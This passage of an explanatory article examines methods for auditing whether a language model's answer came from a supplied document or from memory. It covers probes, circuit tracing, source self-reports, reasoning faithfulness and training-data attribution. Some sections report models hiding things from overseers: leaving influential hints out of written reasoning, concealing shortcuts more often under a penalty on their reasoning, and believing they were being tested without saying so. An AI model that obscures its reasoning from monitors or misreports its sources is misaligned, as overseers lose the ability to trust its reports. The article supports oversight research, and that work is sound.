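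Suppose the auditor uses the probe on the 70 answers that her closed-book control left undecided, and it labels 61 of them "read". She has learned that the model's activations on those 61 answers resemble its activations when it copies a name it can't produce without the source. This is better evidence than the text of the answers, but she doesn't know the probe's error rate on answers like these.

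She can't get one by forcing the model to use a particular source, because she would have to disable the other source, and then the answer would no longer be overdetermined. Disabling the other source inside the model doesn't help either. If she blocks attention to the page about leave and the model still answers "28", that shows only that recall was sufficient, which she already knew from the closed-book control.

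An answer may also have more than one source. Boer and colleagues cite earlier work which found that signals from the passage and from the weights coexist in a model's activations, without one suppressing the other. A probe with two labels assigns only one of them, even if both sources contributed.

Many answers in a staff manual also differ from those in AttriWiki. The software that chose the names excluded numbers, quantities and exact dates, so the probe was not trained on answers like "28 days". "14 days" for a half-time employee and "France" for the head office in Lyon fit neither label, because each combines something in the document with something the model learned in training. Boer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when the answer contains no clear name.

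### Comparing activations with and without the document

Yu and colleagues deliberately studied text that a model could have either read or recalled. Their method runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and compares the activations at the last token of the prompt:

sₗ = (hₗ with document − hₗ without document) · vₗ

Here l is the layer, and vₗ is the direction in which these differences vary most across documents. The calculation gives one number for each of 10 to 23 layers, and a classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

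The researchers tested the method on nine models, using 250 short Wikipedia passages, and measured its performance by AUC. This is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random passage from the training data than to a random passage from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The method's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Simpler methods, based on the probability the model assigns to the text, had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60.

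That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the simpler methods had no access to activations. A classifier that used only the model's final-layer activations for the passage, with no second run, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the full method. It did better than the full method on both Llama models. Yu and colleagues also report scores of 0.97 to 0.98 for a version that used the training-data labels to choose the directions. Those scores are probably inflated, because 100 of the 250 test passages were also used to choose the directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues report 0.778 in their main results and 0.957 in a later comparison on what seems to be the same task, and they don't explain the difference.

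The method detects whether a document was in the training data, so even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from. A model can take an answer from a document it is given even if it was also trained on that document, and it can recall from training a fact that a new document happens to contain. Yu and colleagues state that the method does not certify which source a model used for any individual answer, and describe it as a first step towards a method that could.

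The staff manual is private, so it was probably never in the training data, and an ideal version of the method would report this for every page. But the model could still recall the 28 days from websites about employment law. The method would give the auditor the same result whether or not the model had used the page.

### Old articles and new articles

It is also doubtful that the main experiment detected training data. The passages that Yu and colleagues count as training data come from versions of Wikipedia before 20 March 2017, and the others date from after 1 February 2018. All nine models are several years newer than either group, and developers routinely train on recent copies of Wikipedia, so many of the later passages were probably in the training data too.

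The groups certainly differ in age. Later articles mention later events, people and years, and a classifier could use the activations to tell old subjects from new ones. The researchers checked whether differences in topic explained their result by pairing each older passage with the most similar newer one. The scores for three models changed by no more than 0.06. But a passage about the 2014 World Cup paired with one about the 2018 World Cup still differs in date, so this check doesn't rule out age as the explanation.

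Results on two further datasets differ. One compares excerpts from books in a known training collection with excerpts from books outside it, and the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on three models. This is better evidence, although the developers of these models have not published lists of their training data. On the other dataset, the method scored 0.49 to 0.55 on the same models, which is no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to the two groups of documents coming from different collections. That explanation is strange, because documents from different collections should be easier to tell apart. A more convincing test would use passages of the same age and type, and a model whose developer has published its training data.

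### Looking for separate recall and reasoning

An auditor checking whether the model inferred "14" needs to tell inference from recall. This would be easier if the two happened in different parts of the model. Several studies have looked for such a division, but they mostly compare different types of question rather than different ways of reaching the same answer.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared activations on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They identified the layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer) and neurons that were more active on each type, and then disabled them:

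| What the researchers disabled | Change in recall (%) | Change in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Components linked to recall | −15 | −2 |
| Components linked to reasoning | −3 | −14 |
| Random components | −2 | −2 |

We would expect this pattern if recall and reasoning were partly separate. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers changed the computation and observed the effect. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five, and most answers were unaffected. The abstract reports the same pattern for three families of models, while the methods section describes experiments on one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The abstract also describes reasoning as occurring in the deeper layers, but the layers that consistently favored reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

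Another problem is that some of the reasoning questions may be answerable without reasoning. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and asks which continent Paris is in. The model could copy "Europe" from the prompt, or recall that Paris is in Europe without using the premises. For questions like this, the supposed difference between recall and reasoning may be a difference between recalling an answer and finding it in the prompt.

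In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether a single direction in a model's activations separates reasoning from recall. The study used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. One direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.991. The two groups use different vocabulary, so the direction may simply represent what a question is about. Nabi recorded the activations before the model began its answer. The paper avoids calling the trivia group "memorization" because a model could answer a trivia question in more than one way.

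Nabi's more useful result for an auditor came from comparing the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The direction that separated the two groups had turned by about 63 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.45). A new probe for the changed model again separated the groups perfectly, so the information was still there but in a different form. An auditor who kept using her old probe after an update might get worse results without noticing.

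*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 benchmarks, some mainly about knowledge and others mainly about reasoning. Among other things, it measured how many activations in the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B were close to zero. This number did not differ significantly between the two kinds of benchmark. It did vary among individual benchmarks, but much of that variation shrank when every prompt ended with the same word, "Answer:". An effect that depends on the last word of the prompt is unlikely to show how a model reached its answer.

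A second test in the same study did find a difference. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct option in a multiple-choice question before the model started its reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes beat a simple baseline by 69 and 22 percentage points on two sets of science questions, and by 18 and 11 points on questions about logic and mathematics. For the other two models, the probes barely beat the baseline on logic and mathematics. This suggests that facts a model can recall are often available before it writes anything, but that answers it has to work out are available less often.

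That result could be useful when a model quotes the manual and then draws a conclusion. If a probe can read "28" from the activations before the model has quoted anything, the quotation did not produce the number. The number might still have come from the manual, because the model has already processed all of it. Wang and colleagues tested types of task rather than individual answers, and they describe their findings as associations, not causes.

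### Tracing a two-step answer

Circuit tracing, a method that maps how the concepts represented inside a model affect one another, is the closest anyone has come to following an inference from start to finish. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

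Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They worked out which features had contributed to which others, and to the answer. The resulting graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a parallel shortcut that skips the Texas step.

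Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested its predictions on the real model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain unless the model used the state to find the capital.

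This is good evidence that the model made an inference, but not that it inferred from a document. The prompt doesn't say which state Dallas is in or what that state's capital is, so the model recalled both facts. An auditor could try the same method on the head office in Lyon, replacing the features for Lyon with those for Geneva to see whether the answer changes from France to Switzerland. If it did, the answer would depend on the city. If not, the model might be relying on what it knows about the company.

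In the Dallas example, the model seems to have both inferred the answer and recalled it through the shortcut in the same computation, which makes it harder to judge whether the model complied. The instruction to use only the supplied text and necessary inference does not specify how much recall would violate it. Circuit tracing could in principle estimate how much recall and inference each contributed, but someone would still have to choose a limit.

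The method is also especially limited for documents, because the substitute replaces only the MLP layers and takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. Attention carries information from the manual into the reply, so a graph can show that information from page 2 contributed to the answer, but it can't explain why the model attended to page 2. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

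Newer tools produce results that are easier to read. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", which lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they call the work preliminary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

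An auditor could use such a tool to look for signs of the legal minimum while the assistant answers a question about leave. But the tool's training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, not explicitly for being faithful. Even an accurate description would only show that the model had the legal minimum in its activations, not that the model used it. To test use, she would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changed. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) applies a similar intervention to a model's report of its own source.

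All of this evidence comes from short, simple answers. In AttriWiki, each answer is one name from one passage. Yu and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, and the circuit for Dallas ends in one word. None of these studies traces an answer that combines several rules from a long manual, or one that requires a judgment, such as whether four days off for an emergency would be reasonable. In such a reply, no single token contains the result the way "Austin" does.

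### Who can look inside

Probes and circuit tracing require access to a model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can get these from a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen. A company that uses a closed model through an API receives only the reply, so its auditor would have to rely on tests run by the developer. The auditor could test an open model instead, but the results would not apply to the assistant the company uses.

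Boer and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, so access to a model's internal states is not enough. They also note that retraining the model will often mean retraining the probe. If the model has learned new facts, the researchers must also repeat the tests of what it knows, since it may now be able to recall a name that it once had to read.

Running the method takes little time by comparison. Yu and colleagues built a prototype server that checks a reply in about a quarter of a second on average, though they have not tried it in a real product. This speed is of little use to an auditor as long as the method can't identify the source of a single answer.

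Developers have their own reasons to improve these tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more.

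Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly for misaligned behavior, such as a model trying to cover up something it was not allowed to do. To tell whether a model read "28" or remembered it, even an auditor with full access to Claude would need to build a separate test and find cases with a known answer to check it against.

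## Asking the model where its answer came from

An auditor who can't inspect a model's activations can still ask it for its source. If the assistant tells an employee she gets 28 days of leave, the auditor can ask whether the figure came from the manual or from memory. The developer can also have the model label each sentence as it writes. The prompt in *GenProve* (2026) requires the model to tag each factual sentence with the source document, the relevant sentence in it, and a label for how the two sentences are related (quotation, compression or inference). The 14 days for a half-time employee would get the label "inference". But all three labels describe a relation to a supplied document, so a model that recalled the 28 days from memory has no accurate label to choose.

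*INDRA* (2026), a tool for exploring the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries, does have a label for recall. The model marks claims that rely on its training as "Domain Knowledge" and claims that go beyond a literal reading of the documents as "Interpretation". Its designers don't rely on the model to apply the first label correctly, so a separate script adds that label to any claim it can't verify in the supplied text. This makes the label more dependable, but a label added by the script shows only that the claim lacks support in the text. The script would never flag the 28 days, because that figure is in the manual, whether the model read it there or recalled it from training.

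A model's own label could be more useful than the script's if it contained some information about how the model produced the answer. That depends on how the model chooses the label.

### How a model produces a source report

*Context or Knowledge* investigates this in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from the Qwen family. The experiments change the models' key-value cache. For every token it processes, a model stores two lists of numbers at each layer, a key k and a value v, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token's query q with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

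aₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √n) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √n)

output = Σₜ aₜvₜ

Here aₜ is the weight on token t and n is the length of a key. The stored numbers depend on both the token and the text before it. The word "France" in a question gets different keys and values after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Researchers can therefore keep every word of a conversation the same and change only what the model has stored about it.

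The paper considers three explanations of how a model decides what to report:

- **H1:** It looks at the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
- **H2:** It compares the answer with its parametric knowledge.
- **H3:** It reads a trace that its earlier computation left in the cache.

In each run, the model saw a one-sentence document and a question. The prompt told it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. It then had to name the source of its answer as "context" (the document) or "knowledge". These are the expected results for the question "What is the capital of France?":

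| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers started with 155 facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. They kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. They kept 92% to 100% of runs, except for the smaller OLMo model's runs with an irrelevant fact. They kept only 81% to 82% of those, mainly because the model refused to answer in the others.

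To test H1, the researchers waited until a model had answered "Tokyo", then either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, and then asked for the source. The reported source did not change in any of the four models, although the models could quote the new sentence. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory also still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document that gave Paris as the capital.

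They then used two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris". The document gave the answer in only one of the runs. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing the second run's document. In every eligible case, the report matched the run the cache came from, in both directions and in all four models. H2 can't explain this because the answer was "Paris" before and after the change. Copying the cache between two runs of the same kind changed nothing. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the run the cache came from.

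On the two smaller models, the researchers also found which part of the cache mattered. They averaged the difference in values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, which gave a direction d for each layer, and then added or subtracted a multiple of it:

v′ = v ± αd

With α = 3, this edit reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. After the edit, a model that had answered "Tokyo" could still repeat its answer and quote the document that contained it, but it reported that the answer came from its own knowledge. A model can therefore misreport where its answer came from even when it can still read the source document.

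### What the trace might record

These experiments show that the report depends on what happened while the model was answering, so the model isn't just making up a plausible story when asked. But the trace could record either that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. The direction d can't show which, because it comes from comparing runs that differed in both respects.

*Context or Knowledge* tried to separate the two by keeping the false document and changing the instruction, so that the model either followed or distrusted the document. The resulting direction also changed the model's reports. But the model's answers differed between the two instructions, so the direction may partly reflect the answer itself. The paper concludes that neither direction is a pure signal of use.

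One experiment does connect the trace to the source the model uses. In each test, the researchers used the original direction to push the model against its instruction while it was still answering. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's false fact to the true one. Pushing towards the document switched 85% and 73% the other way. Random changes switched at most 4.1% of answers in three of these four tests and 24% in the other. Still, a signal that meant only "the document has an answer" might have the same effect, because it would give the model a reason to rely on the document.

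The position of the trace also doesn't show that the model records whether evidence is available before it starts to answer. In three of the four models, copying the cache for the question alone changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while copying the cache for the answer alone changed 3% at most. But the question's part of the cache includes the last tokens before the answer, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

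The share of runs the study kept gives some indication of how accurate source reports are, though the study was not designed to measure this. When only one source could have produced the answer, as with "Tokyo" or the sentence about snow, the models usually gave the right label. When the document gave Paris and the model could also have answered Paris without it, the researchers expected "context" and discarded any run in which the model reported "knowledge". Some of those reports may have been correct. Nobody knows which source produced the answer in such cases, and researchers cannot validate source probes for the same reason.

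As with the source probes, there were only two labels, and neither fits an inference. The answer "France" depends on both the document and the recalled premise that Lyon is in France, so either "context" or "knowledge" would describe only part of where it came from. A developer can easily add a third label, "inferred", but these results give no reason to think that models would apply it correctly. The results also come from only one wording of the source question and very short answers.

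### Asking later in the conversation

The timing of the question may also matter. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could tell who had produced a word earlier in a conversation. The user supplied either a pair of words or only the first, leaving the model to make up the second. The model then had to classify the second word as supplied or self-generated.

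When the question came straight after the pair, the models recognized their own words every time. In a second experiment, they answered the questions only after going through 10 or 20 pairs. They correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38.5% and 76.3%, so the models tended to credit the user with words they had produced themselves. Their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

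This tests memory of who produced an item, not whether a model can tell a fact it read from a fact it learned in training. Remembering who produced an item is in principle much easier, because the conversation shows who wrote each word. An auditor should ask about each answer as soon as the assistant gives it, rather than go through twenty answers at the end.

### Models' judgments of their own recall

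To label an answer "inferred", a model would need some sense of whether it can work the answer out or only remembers it. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that models confuse the two, and that familiar problems make them overestimate their ability to reason. Their test had four steps:

1. A model writes a task in science, technology, engineering or medicine that it is confident it can solve, and confirms this in response to a second prompt.
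2. Software replaces technical terms with equivalent ones, translates the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changes the numbers by about 15% and reorders lists.
3. The model either solves the altered task or declares it infeasible.
4. The researchers count how often its verdict has changed.

Each of four models wrote 34 tasks per subject, and the software made three altered versions of each task, for 408 altered tasks per model. MIRAGE is the share of altered tasks that the model declares infeasible. SKEW is the share of pairs with differing verdicts among the original task and its three altered versions.

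| Model | MIRAGE | SKEW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o rejected 79% of the altered versions of tasks it had written and called feasible. Kale and Nadadur interpret this as a sign that its confidence in the originals came from memorised solutions. They argue that a model able to solve a problem by reasoning should also be confident about an equally difficult version.

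There are other explanations. New terms and numbers can make a technical problem incoherent, and the researchers checked only 10% of the altered tasks by hand. Only the altered tasks came with a prompt inviting the model to declare the task infeasible, so the prompt itself may have caused some of the rejections. The measures also don't account for whether the models could solve either version. A model that rejects an altered task may be underestimating its ability on that task rather than overestimating its ability on the original.

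SKEW is hard to interpret as well. A model that rejects all three altered versions gets 0.5, even though it treated them identically. Claude's overall SKEW of 0.32 is lower than its score in any of the four subjects (0.36 to 0.48), which can't be right if the overall score is an average. The study is good evidence that a model's statements about what it can do change when the problem looks different, but much weaker evidence that memorisation is the reason. No model in the study was asked to label an answer as recalled or reasoned.

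*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested more directly whether models know what is in their memory. When a model couldn't produce a word, it could report either that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or that it didn't know the word. The researchers compared these reports with whether the model could recognize the word:

odds ratio = (odds of reporting "I know it" for words it recognizes) / (odds of reporting "I know it" for words it doesn't recognize)

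An odds ratio of 1 means the report carries no information. The researchers found a ratio of roughly 1 across the settings where models made such reports neither very rarely nor almost always. Asking straight after the failed attempt made some models report "I know it" far more often, but the odds ratio was still only 1.06.

Models have some ability to predict whether they will answer correctly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests this without self-reports by letting a model either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most of the models tested were more likely to keep questions they had got right earlier. However, the correlation was never higher than 0.32, and some of it may come from surface clues such as the length of the question. This ability also concerns whether an answer is right rather than where it came from, so an assistant that correctly recalls the 28 days from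 memory should still be confident.

A model's confidence might even be misleading about where its answer came from. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that models were much more overconfident when they had partial or outdated parametric knowledge than when they had no relevant knowledge or reasoned from supplied evidence. An assistant relying on an old, partly learned figure for paid leave may sound just as sure as one using the manual.

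### Written reasoning as a second kind of report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor could search that reasoning for signs of recall. If the assistant writes "the legal minimum in Britain is 28 days" before it turns to the manual, that is good evidence that it recalled the figure, though not that its answer depended on the figure. If it never mentions the legal minimum, the auditor needs to know how often written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer.

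Researchers usually test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), published when models that show their reasoning were new, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

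Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some models now do much better than the early results suggested. When the hint was an answer the user suggested, the average was 53.9%. These rates depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

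Models mention hints far less often in the reply than in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Reply only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

An auditor who read only the replies would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases. Reading the reasoning as well would have raised that to 88%. That figure probably overstates how often the model admitted relying on the hint, because the method searches for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer.

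Models may also be less likely to acknowledge hints that help them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct fact from training is more like a helpful hint, so models may be especially unlikely to mention it. That is a guess, because these tests all put the hint in the prompt, where researchers can confirm that it mattered by removing it and asking again. They can't remove the legal minimum from a model's weights, so the tests don't measure how often written reasoning omits recall. The forecasting results give some indication that this happens, since the models' reasoning looked compliant even where their scores suggested that they had used forbidden knowledge.

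The auditor could run her own hint test. She puts a web page about employment law next to the manual, tells the assistant to ignore the page, and asks whether four days off for an emergency would be reasonable. She asks several times with the page and several times without it. If the page changes the answers, she can count how often the reasoning mentions it. This would measure how openly the assistant reports using one forbidden source, but not how openly it reports using the knowledge in its weights.

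Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

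In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though this comparison covers only two runs. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts.

A company could easily create the same pressure by accident. Suppose it trains its assistant to follow the manual and deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions employment law. The assistant might learn to stop using its knowledge of employment law, or only to stop mentioning it. Either change would avoid the penalty equally well, and the auditor would lose one of the few places where recalled knowledge sometimes appears.

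## Searching or restricting the training data

A model can only recall what it learned in training. If the training text never mentioned 28 days of leave, the assistant must have taken the figure from the manual or guessed it. An auditor could search the training text for the figure, or use a model trained without it. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training text, so much of the research on searching uses open models.

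### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a reply with all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train one of these models. It works like this:

1. Find every passage of the reply that also occurs word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool ignores any passage that is part of a longer match.
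2. Score each passage by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Keep the passages with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a reply of 400 tokens, the tool keeps 20.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the question and reply, giving rare words more weight.

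The search takes only about 4.5 seconds on average because the software has already sorted every starting point in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the sentence, but not that it did so or that it recalled the sentence for this reply. A closed-book control could test whether the model learned the sentence. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the reply or as support for it. For example, if the assistant copies "28 days of paid leave a year" from the manual, and websites about employment law use the same phrase, the tool will still find those websites.

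The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can reproduce a fact from its training data in different words. For example, a search for "28 days" would miss a website that gives the legal minimum as 5.6 weeks, although the two are equal for someone who works five days a week. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names of variables and functions. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each changed name broke a long match into short ones that many documents share.

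Searching the training data for every sentence that mentions both parts of a fact might not show whether a model could produce that fact without being given it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained two small models on Wikipedia. For the second, they removed sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one part if it was fairly rare. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested, and the second still got about 400 of those right. A fact counted only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings, usually among dozens of options, so random guessing can't explain the result. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have made an educated guess from related text. Either way, the second model could produce many facts that a search of its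 training data would probably have missed.

### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Instead of looking for matching words, an auditor could ask how the answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data. Finding out directly would mean retraining the model for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

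Here z is a training document, q is the question with the model's answer, and L is the loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. ∇L is the gradient, a list of how the loss would change with each weight. H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. A high score means that training on the document made the answer more likely.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, which is rarely true of language models.

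Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to study whether reasoning answers draw on different documents from factual ones. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents:

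| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a method instead. The top 100 documents included the procedure for calculating the slope of a line, as code or a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which was mostly not true of factual questions. If this holds for the half-time employee, the answer "14 days" depends more on training documents about arithmetic than on documents about leave.

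However, the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most important ones may have been missing. The sample may also have contained few complete answers to the reasoning questions. When the researchers searched part of it, they found a full answer to only one of 20 arithmetic questions. They found individual steps for 13 of the 20, but in documents outside the top 500, which is better evidence that the models weren't retrieving those steps. The results apply to types of question, so they can't show how a model reached any one answer.

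Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the relevant documents when researchers know which sentences taught the model a fact. They used only facts that the model failed to learn without those sentences. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, at most 35% named both parts of it. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% named only one part, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences may have affected the answer, but an auditor who read them would not find the fact in them.

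Keyword search can be better than attribution methods at finding the right training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in a test with 25 facts and added distractors, no attribution method found more than 30% of the right documents, while keyword search found all of them.

Influence scores are also less reliable when several sources could each have produced the answer. With the manual in the prompt, the assistant would give "28" a probability close to one even if a particular website had been missing from its training data. It may also have learned the figure from thousands of other pages. Every page could therefore get a score near zero even if the model recalled the answer.

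### Testing whether a document was in the training data

When the training data is secret, an auditor can look for signs that a model was trained on a particular document. Membership tests usually rely on the fact that training on a text makes the model assign it a higher probability. But some texts are easier to predict than others, and documents inside and outside the training data often differ in age or subject, as they did in the Wikipedia test by Yu and colleagues.

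Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated the last stage of the model's official training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original text. The Allen Institute had already released the model trained without them, so the researchers could calculate each document's gain:

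gain(d) = L_with(d) − L_without(d)

In this formula, L is the average log-probability per token. When the researchers added a document the model had not seen before once, its gain was on average 0.0221 higher than its partner's, so one exposure made each token about 2% more probable. Scientific papers that the researchers never added also became more probable, by 0.0421, because the model had trained on similar papers. A rise in probability therefore does not prove that a particular document was in the training data.

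The effect was too small and variable to identify most single documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents added to the training data once. The best version, which used a more refined score and a separate threshold for each kind of document, detected 31.4%. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test detected most papers once they had appeared in the training data somewhere between four and eight times.

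Collections are also easier to test. Using a model trained without the documents for comparison, the researchers would need 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the tested model had trained on the set. But no outside auditor would have that comparison model. The researchers would need 14 pairs if they instead used a model that had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if they used the published version from before the last stage of training.

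A company that suspects its staff manual has leaked onto the web could test many of its pages together if it has similar pages that never leaked and access to token probabilities. A positive result would show that the model had trained on at least some of the pages, but not that the assistant recalled the 28 days. A negative result would not rule out recall, because the model could have learned the figure elsewhere.

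### Teaching a model to name its training documents

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to name the document that contained its answer, instead of searching the training data for it. They gave each document an identifier and continued training a model on text that included the identifiers. They then trained it on questions about half of the documents, with replies that gave the answer followed by the document's identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

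The 100,000 documents contained facts about invented people. One document's identifier was "bro-goo-aus-joh", formed from the surnames of the four people in it. The researchers report that the models could cite documents from the second half reasonably well, but that it was important to train them on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from these copies, so a correct identifier gave the only source the model could have learned it from. But the figure of 28 days appears on many websites, and a model could name one of them after learning the fact mostly from others. The model also writes the identifier after the answer, so it could be choosing a document that fits the answer, as models do when they post-rationalize citations. The study did not test a model that also had documents in its prompt, so we don't know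 whether such a model would correctly choose between citing the manual and citing its training data.

### Documents newer than the model

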